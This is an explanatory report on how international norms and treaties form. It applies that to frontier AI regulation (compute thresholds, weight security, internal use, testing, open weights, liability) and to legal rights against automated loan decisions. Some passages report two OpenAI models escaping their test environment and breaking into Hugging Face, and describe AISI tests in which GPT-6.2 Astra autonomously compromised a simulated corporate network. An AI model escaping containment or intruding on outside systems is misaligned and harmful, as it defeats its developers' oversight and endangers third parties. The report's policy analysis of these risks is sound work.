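# International Norms for Frontier AI and for People Subject to Automated Decisions

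## What an international norm is and how one forms

An international norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for states or companies, whether or not it is legally binding. Efforts to set such norms for artificial intelligence (AI) address two subjects. The first is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. The second is automated decisions, which are decisions about people that a computer system makes or largely determines, such as whether someone gets a loan. No treaty with worldwide membership sets general rules for either.

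Suppose a company based in one country trains a model more capable than any before it, using a data centre it rents in a second country, and customers in a hundred others use the model over the internet. If the model is good at breaking into hospital networks, the first hospital to lose its records may be in a country that had no say in how the company tested the model. That country can ban the model at home, but the ban won't stop an attacker abroad from using it. The company's own government can require tests, but the company may then move its next training run to another country, or a rival elsewhere may train a similar model without testing it.

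Suppose a woman applies for a loan, a scoring system rates her too low, and the lender refuses. The lender bought the system from a foreign vendor, which treats its workings as a trade secret. Her right to learn why she was refused, or to ask for a person to review the decision, depends on where she lives. Even in a country that gives her those rights, the lender may not know the reasons, and the regulator will struggle to make a vendor abroad open its files. Her loss is small compared with a hospital's, but the same fault can turn people away in every country where the vendor has customers.

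National law falls short in both cases, though to different degrees. A government can do a good deal alone to help the loan applicant, because she and the lender are usually both on its territory, but it can do very little about a dangerous model trained in another country.

### Norms, binding texts and custom

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement that a norm is a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The word "appropriate" implies a shared judgement about what one ought to do, so a common habit is not by itself a norm. Norms can also be bad. Slavery, for example, lasted as long as it did partly because many people thought it proper.

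Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in how governments justify their actions. In the 1990s the United States repeatedly explained why it needed land mines in South Korea, which it would not have had to do without an emerging norm against mines. A government that breaks a norm can therefore still provide evidence that the norm exists by justifying what it did.

Some norms are also law. A binding instrument is a text, usually a treaty, that creates legal duties for the states that have accepted it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the conditions: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and it must be in writing. A text's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. "Convention", "agreement" and "protocol" can all name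 treaties. States often use "declaration" to signal that they are only stating aspirations, as at Rio in 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

Soft law usually refers to declarations, principles, guidelines and pledges that set expectations without creating legal duties. The term is old, but scholars have never reached a consensus about it (Guzman and Meyer, 2010, *International Soft Law*). Most of what the United Nations produces is soft law. The world has no single legislature, and UN resolutions are generally not binding (Ku and Diehl, 2009, *International Law*), although they can serve as evidence of customary international law.

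Custom is law that states make by their conduct. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) describes it as a general practice that states accept as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. It need not be old, which leaves some room for custom on AI. But the conduct of companies does not count as practice, so even if every AI developer tested its models in the same way, that alone would not create a custom. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is also exempt from the rule for as long as it keeps objecting.

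### The steps of a treaty

A treaty usually passes through seven steps before it changes anything for an AI company or a loan applicant.

1. Mandate. A group of states, often inside an international organisation, agrees to open negotiations and settles what they will cover.
2. Negotiation. Governments send representatives, most of whom need a document called "full powers" that entitles them to act for the state.
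3. Adoption. The negotiating states fix the wording. At a conference that they have called for the purpose, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another procedure. Some forums use a consensus rule, under which a single objecting state can block the text.
4. Signature. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue. The signatory does take on one duty, to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
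5. Ratification. The state formally accepts the treaty's duties. The interval after signature gives its government time to win approval at home. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect. Many treaties also allow reservations, by which a state accepts the whole but excludes certain provisions for itself.
6. Entry into force. Treaties among many states commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes from particular kinds of state, and sometimes a waiting period after that. The treaty then binds the states that consented to it and no others.
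7. National law. Each party gives the treaty effect at home, often by passing a statute.

Treaties of this kind put duties on states. In the two cases, the company has to run a safety test and the lender has to give a reason only once a national law requires it, which is the seventh step.

Any of the steps can take years. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the source of most of these rules, entered into force in January 1980. Its 1986 companion, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999. Negotiators can save time with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties, creates a standing body, and leaves the detail to later texts or national law. States did this for the ozone layer, adopting a general convention in 1985 and then the Montreal Protocol, with specific obligations, in 1987.

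### How a norm spreads

Somebody first has to persuade governments to want a rule. Finnemore and Sikkink's article is the standard account of how that happens, and it divides the life of a norm into three stages.

In the first stage, emergence, people with strong views about proper conduct work through an organisation to win over a first group of states. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war.

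If enough states accept the norm, a second stage, the cascade, begins. Governments adopt the norm quickly, even where no domestic movement demands it. States that already hold the norm praise and censure the others, sometimes backing their words with sanctions, and campaigners and international organisations add to the pressure. Governments give in because they want legitimacy at home and abroad, they want to belong, and their leaders care what others think of them. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

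Women's suffrage supplies the best numbers. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and none of them did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, many with no such pressure. Land mines moved far faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 joined the Ottawa treaty that December. (They write that these states "ratified" it. What the states did that month was sign.)

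In both campaigns, the tipping point came when roughly a third of the world's states had accepted the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that tipping rarely happens earlier. A third of today's 193 UN members is about 64. They call this rule of thumb tentative and concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or given criteria for predicting when they will. The threshold is a weak basis for predicting the next tipping point because scholars identified it afterwards, in campaigns that had succeeded.

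Some states also count for more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without it. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because both produced mines, and their support in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. Moral standing can have a similar effect, as South Africa's did under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the mine ban did without the United States.

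For frontier AI, which states adopt a norm matters more than how many do. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so if 64 states with no frontier developers adopted a norm on training, it would constrain almost nobody. Nearly every country has lenders, however, so each government that adopts a norm on automated lending protects some people straight away.

A norm's content may also affect whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Margaret Keck and Sikkink which found that two kinds of norm spread well between countries. One kind prohibits bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where the causal chain is short, and the other calls for legal equality of opportunity. The refused loan fits the second kind fairly well. The worst harms people fear from frontier AI are bodily, but the causal chain from a training run to a victim is long, and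 much of it is still conjecture. Not everyone accepts that content determines whether a norm spreads. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states never prohibited.

### Whether norms last

Norms can weaken after they succeed, but the three stages suggest movement in only one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink said that many norms fail before the tipping point but wrote little about later decline. By the 2010s researchers were more sceptical that norms move only one way. Deitelhoff et al. (2013) noted that colleagues now described the prohibition of torture, once apparently stable, as eroding. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six cases to show how challengers can eliminate a once-strong norm.

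*Why norms rarely die* responds by examining norms that have supposedly died, including those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and argues that all of them survive. Compliance rises and falls, and governments reinterpret a norm or carve out exceptions, without the norm disappearing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a norm's death. If violators' excuses are evidence that a norm still exists, repeated violations do not prove that it has gone.

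*International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares six norms, including the whaling moratorium and the bans on torture and the slave trade. It found that norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claim, and to stay robust when the dispute was over how to apply them. If that pattern holds, a norm that people may contest automated decisions could survive continuing disputes about which decisions qualify, but would probably weaken if governments began to deny that anyone is owed a review. The finding rests on six cases, and *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that scholars still reach competing conclusions about when norms weaken. The objection that norms can erode seriously weakens the idea that internalisation is permanent, but leaves the account of how norms spread mostly intact.

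### Hard law or soft law

States that agree on a norm must still decide how firmly to commit themselves. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal published the best-known analysis of that choice in 2000, and *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) sets it out in detail. Abbott and Snidal use "soft" more broadly than most lawyers do. They grade an arrangement on how binding it is, how precise it is, and how far it delegates interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court. A binding treaty is therefore soft in precision if it is so vague that each party can do as it likes.

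Hard law makes promises believable, because a state that breaks them faces heavier sanctions or more damage to its reputation. Citizens can often rely on it in national courts, and it can set up bodies to monitor the parties and fill gaps the drafters left. States tend to choose it when cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful. However, they give up some sovereignty, the bargaining is long and hard, and the text is difficult to change when circumstances do.

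Soft law takes less time and effort to agree. It leaves governments freer, tolerates differences between countries and is easier to revise as people learn. Companies and other non-state bodies can take part directly. States may even promise more in a soft text, since they need not worry about enforcement. Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law sometimes prepares the way for a treaty, but they think it is often the better choice in its own right.

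Frontier AI has features that favour both soft law and hard law. The technology changes within months and experts disagree about the risks, which favours soft law. But a developer may gain a great deal by skipping costly precautions that its rivals observe, and states want hard law in that situation. The loan applicant's case is simpler because she needs a rule she can invoke against a lender, and a declaration will not give her one unless her country legislates.

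Whichever form states choose, a norm can have high compliance without changing anyone's conduct. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. For example, a company that would have tested its model anyway complies with a testing pledge, but the pledge did not cause the testing.

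Shaffer and Pollack warn that states that dislike an existing rule also promote a new text in another forum to undermine it. Earlier writers treated hard and soft law as alternatives, or as steps that build on one another. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to undermine rules this way above all when powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. For AI, this means that more texts will not necessarily bring more agreement.

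### What "no international framework" means

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). No such framework exists yet.

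Many narrower texts do exist. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation, has a convention on AI, and the 2026 labour convention on digital platform work covers one sector. Other texts are voluntary, such as the agreement technology executives signed with US President Donald Trump in September 2026. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes that agreement as mainly about self-regulation. Older human rights treaties still apply when a state uses computers, although their drafters did not have AI in mind.

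No single instrument is binding, covers AI generally and has members across the world. A UN resolution would not be binding even if all 193 members voted for it. A treaty open to every state would not have members across the world until states from every region had ratified it.

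## What international rules leave open for frontier AI

A developer in California might train a new model, use it for months in its own research, sell access to it in Europe and New York, and later publish a version that anyone can download. No worldwide treaty sets a duty at any of these steps. The Council of Europe's regional convention imposes duties on states and specifies no tests for models, and companies' promises at summits are voluntary. The developer's legal duties come mostly from the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California statute, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will add more from 1 January 2027, and China's rules on generative AI would apply if the company offered the model to the public there.

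### Which models count

Legislators who want safety duties to begin before a model is released need a definition of "frontier" that they can apply before anyone has measured what the model can do. The EU, California and New York use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that could spread across the Union's market. California and New York set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserve their fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. China's Interim Measures of 2023 have no compute threshold. Their strictest duties apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, so they may cover a modest chatbot but not a powerful model in a laboratory.

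Fixed compute thresholds go out of date. As chips get cheaper, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. Training methods also improve, so a dangerous model may need less compute than legislators assumed. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 10²⁵ (10²⁶ divided by nine), and California's law would not cover the new model. Thresholds also miss ability that a model gains after training, for instance when a user lets it work longer on a problem.

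The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model that falls below it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to pass before they took effect.

A capability threshold depends instead on what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A capability threshold stays useful for longer than a compute threshold, but someone has to run the tests, and in OpenAI's case the company wrote the definition itself. SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds, which they must publish in a safety framework, and the state can penalise them for not following that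 framework.

| Rule | Who comes under it | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
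| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report at release, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
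| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Control content; for services that could sway opinion, pass a security assessment and file the algorithm | Suspension of the service, and fines under other statutes | In force since August 2023 |

A developer with €50 billion in turnover could owe the EU as much as €1.5 billion in fines, while a single violation of SB 53 could cost it at most $1 million. The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

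### What the EU can enforce

The AI Act applies to companies outside Europe that offer their models there. Since August the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first such remark in connection with specific incidents.

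So far the Office has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its capacity is small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

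A code of practice details duties that the Act states only in general terms. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and following it is a recognised way for a company to show compliance. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties in another way. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed, though Meta refused when the code came out in July 2025.

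The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, leaves most of this unchanged. Parliament approved it in June 2026, and its press release, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as helping with compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. When the package was still a proposal, Lawfare noted that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The loan applicant will therefore wait longer for the Act's protection than the Commission did for its powers over frontier developers.

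### Training and the security of the weights

The California developer needs no permit to begin training. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, the AI Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ operations or of learning that it will. Neither SB 53 nor China's measures require notice that a training run has begun.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for a systemic-risk model and the equipment that holds it, and the code of practice spells out what signatories should do. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights but sets no minimum standard, so a developer with weak security could comply as long as it described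 its practices accurately and followed them.

No international text sets a common standard for protecting model weights from theft. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls requiring licenses to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, but in May it said it would rescind them. A government can still require good security on its own territory, but a theft in a country with lax rules would put all other countries at risk.

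### Use inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it, and some never sell it. Laws cover this internal use less fully. The AI Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market. One of its recitals excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. Lawyers could argue over whether research on the next product is "essential" to it. China's measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

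California's SB 53 goes furthest, requiring a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The state keeps these summaries confidential and does not have to share them with other governments, and nothing requires an outsider to check them.

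This matters because the models companies keep to themselves differ from those on sale and do not always stay where their developers put them. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

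Anthropic has internally used an unreleased model that its August 2026 risk report calls Model 2. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% and 50.3% for two other Anthropic models. But its lead on the company's general capability index equaled only about a month of progress. The blogger thezvi guesses in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this figure is too low.

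The best public evidence on AI that does AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

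Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. These figures all describe benchmark tasks, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

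METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. The argument uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. If AI doubles effective labour, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55), because researchers must wait for computers to run their experiments. If the company also doubles its research computing, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli expects a company whose researchers become more productive to buy more computing for them, and credits that part of the gain to the computing. Whether to credit AI instead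 is partly an accounting choice, but it affects policy. If computing supplies much of the gain, a government could slow internal research by limiting research computing.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its rivals move faster, which is a real concern because publishing research methods could speed up the whole field. METR could still state its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred. But Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

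An earlier episode gives more reason to doubt that company summaries are enough. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR used that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public version could not have noticed this. An inspector would have needed a legal right of access to check the figure without the company's consent.

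### Testing before release

The developer's duties grow once it decides to sell. The AI Act requires it to evaluate a systemic-risk model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks it finds. Signatories of the code also give the AI Office a report on the model's safety around the time of release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that companies do not need its approval to sell them. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but does not require it to use outside evaluators.

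China comes closest to requiring approval before release, since a public chatbot that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. The assessment is largely about content, so a model that is very good at breaking into hospital networks could still pass. The technical standard behind it lists 31 risks and calls for at least 2,000 test questions, many of them on politically forbidden material, discrimination or violations of people's rights.

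A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates what may go unexamined without rules on testing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how OpenAI's models did in the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for measuring hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

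AISI had not deliberately built any weaknesses into the network, which took five months to design, build and secure. In April, AISI had reported the first success on an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

The result is an imperfect forecast of real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be harder to misuse. The network had no security staff defending it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Still, safeguards offer little protection once someone has stolen the weights, and a model that can do this for $168 can try many networks.

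AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model later that month. OpenAI rated its cyber capability "Critical", above the company's highest danger threshold, and AISI agreed that the results supported the rating. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and may have been right, but no international rule required the test, set a result at which the company would have had to hold the model back, or entitled a country whose hospitals might be attacked to see the findings. Common tests would also need frequent revision. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the Zero Energy range: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

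### Open weights and later changes

Finally, the developer publishes the weights of one version for anyone to download. This helps researchers, small companies and countries without developers of their own, and it lets outsiders inspect the model. Publication is also irreversible, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from sale but can't recall copies from thousands of private computers.

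None of the four laws prohibits open release outright. The AI Act excuses free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of open models that do pose systemic risk must still evaluate them and reduce the risks. China's measures apply to services offered to the public in China, so they largely don't cover a company that posts weights for users abroad.

In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed frontier models in cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and it found narrower gaps in later evaluations. It cautioned that these results do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If the pattern did hold, the world would have well under a year to prepare for a downloadable model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, and the AI Office could do little about the people using it.

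Other people can then modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule sensibly exempts the thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it also exempts a person who makes a dangerous version this way. SB 53 requires the original developer to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model. The law's fullest duties would not apply to a small group abroad, because the group's revenue would be too low.

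### Who pays when harm crosses a border

Suppose an attacker uses a modified copy of a frontier model to shut down a hospital in another country, and patients are hurt. The attacker is liable in principle but may be unknown or unable to pay, so the patients' lawyers will seek compensation from the developer. California's SB 53 won't help them, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

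In the EU, a revised directive on product liability treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The patients could claim for their injuries, but the hospital could not, because the directive protects only natural persons. The patients would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult when a criminal has altered the model. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

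A victim who wins a judgment at home must then collect from a company abroad. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments helps when both countries are parties, but the United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has done neither. Claims against the developer's government are even harder, because international law does not normally make a state responsible for what a private company does.

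### The gaps at each stage

| Stage | Existing rule | Whom it binds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | EU notification above 10²⁵ operations | Providers that plan to sell in the EU | Notice to other governments; a shared definition that keeps up with the technology |
| Security of weights | EU duty of adequate protection; SB 53 disclosure of practices | Providers in the EU market; large developers under California law | A common minimum standard |
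| Internal use | SB 53 framework and confidential summaries | Large developers under California law | Outside inspection; coverage of models that a company never sells |
| Testing and release | EU evaluation; SB 53 report; Chinese security assessment | Providers in each market | Common tests, shared results and an agreed point at which release must wait |
| Open weights and modification | EU systemic-risk duties | The original provider, and modifiers who use very large amounts of compute | Any means of recall; duties on people who remove safeguards cheaply |
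| Harm abroad | EU product liability; national courts | Manufacturers and sellers in the EU market | A worldwide rule on who pays, and reliable enforcement of judgments |

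## Legal rights against automated decisions and their limits

Many countries' data protection laws, which govern what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, give refused loan applicants some right to understand or contest an automated decision. The strongest rights in most of these laws apply only to solely automated decisions, in which no person plays a meaningful part, so a lender can often avoid them by having an employee sign off on the computer's recommendation.

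### Six different rights

A person can have at least six different legal rights against an automated decision, and a law can grant any of them without the rest. People often talk about "the right to explanation" or "the right to human review" as if either one covered them all.

| Right | What the lender must do | What the lender may still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Disclose that a computer system makes the decision | Keep its reasons to itself |
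| To an explanation | Describe how the system used her data to reach the result | Leave the refusal in place |
| To give her view | Let her state her case and take it into account | Give her case little weight |
| To contest | Reconsider the decision when she challenges it | Let software do the reconsidering |
| To human review | Assign a person who has the information and authority to change the decision | Uphold the refusal |
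| Not to be subject to a solely automated decision | Give a person a meaningful part in the decision from the start | Rely on the system's output as one factor |

Loan applicants need both an explanation of a refusal and a way to contest it. An explanation alone leaves the refusal in place, and applicants who contest it without one have to guess what to argue.

The rights also differ greatly in how much work they require. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people a day. Telling each applicant that the decision was automated takes one more line in a letter. If 5% ask for human review and each review takes 20 minutes, the lender needs about 17 hours of staff time a day, or roughly two employees. If a person has to consider all 1,000 cases, the lender needs more than 40 employees. This helps explain why legislators usually allow solely automated decisions in some circumstances and require safeguards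 afterwards.

### How the rights spread

Most laws that give people rights against automated decisions descend from France's data protection act of 6 January 1978. The act barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision, and the word "sole" has limited these rights ever since. People could also learn and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

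The European Union took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. Member states had to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as their creditworthiness or work performance. A separate article let people ask about the "logic involved" in such decisions, but few people used either right.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive in 2018. It permits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or on her consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions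 must contain suitable safeguards.

Other regions borrowed the rule with changes. The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection follows the 1995 directive almost word for word. The union adopted the convention in 2014, but it entered into force only in June 2023, after a fifteenth country ratified it.

Brazil's 2018 general data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profiles. The version Congress first passed required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement in December 2018, and Congress tried to restore it the next year, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the change. A Brazilian lender may therefore use an automated system to review an automated credit decision.

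China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people refuse a decision that a company makes solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their interests. They can also demand an explanation of an automated decision with such an effect, even if it was not made solely by automated means. The law also forbids companies to use automated decisions to set unreasonably different prices for different customers.

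### Market access and the adequacy condition

Without a world treaty, two pressures have done much to spread legal rights against automated decisions. One is market access. The GDPR applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company that must build review procedures for its European customers may find it cheaper to use one system for everybody, and it then has less reason to oppose a similar law at home. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect".

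The EU's rules on sending personal data abroad influence governments more directly. Since the 1995 directive, data has been able to flow freely only to countries with adequate protection. The European Commission examines a country's data law, its regulator's independence, its security services' access to data, and the remedies open to foreigners. If the Commission approves, companies can send data there much as they would within the EU. If it doesn't, each exporter needs another legal basis, commonly contract clauses, and may have to check whether local law undermines them. These requirements raise an outsourcing firm's costs on European contracts, so a firm in Manila or Nairobi has a commercial reason to want a stronger data law.

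The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with data privacy laws by 2023. The EU's adequacy condition explains the spread of those laws better than it explains the spread of rights against automated decisions, because a country can meet the condition while giving its own loan applicants little protection against such decisions. The European Commission recognised Japan's data protection as adequate in 2019, although Japan's statute had no general rule on solely automated decisions. The Commission reasoned that a company that had collected someone's data in the EU would usually make the decision itself and would be under EU law. In January 2026 it also recognised Brazil, whose law does not guarantee human review of automated decisions.

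### Convention 108+

Convention 108+ is the closest thing to a global treaty on these rights. It updates the data protection convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, and is open to states outside Europe. The original convention has 55 parties on four continents, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 and 108+*, but it includes no right concerning automated decisions.

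Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is weaker than Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender could let a computer decide as long as the lender considered the applicant's views, and the article does not expressly require a person to consider them. The right also does not apply if a national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

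The convention gives a broader right to an explanation. A person can learn the reasoning behind data processing whenever an organisation applies the results to her. That clause does not include the word "solely", so a loan applicant could use it even if a loan officer had made the final decision. The convention would also extend the transfer condition beyond the EU, because its parties may send personal data to a country outside the treaty only if they secure an appropriate level of protection.

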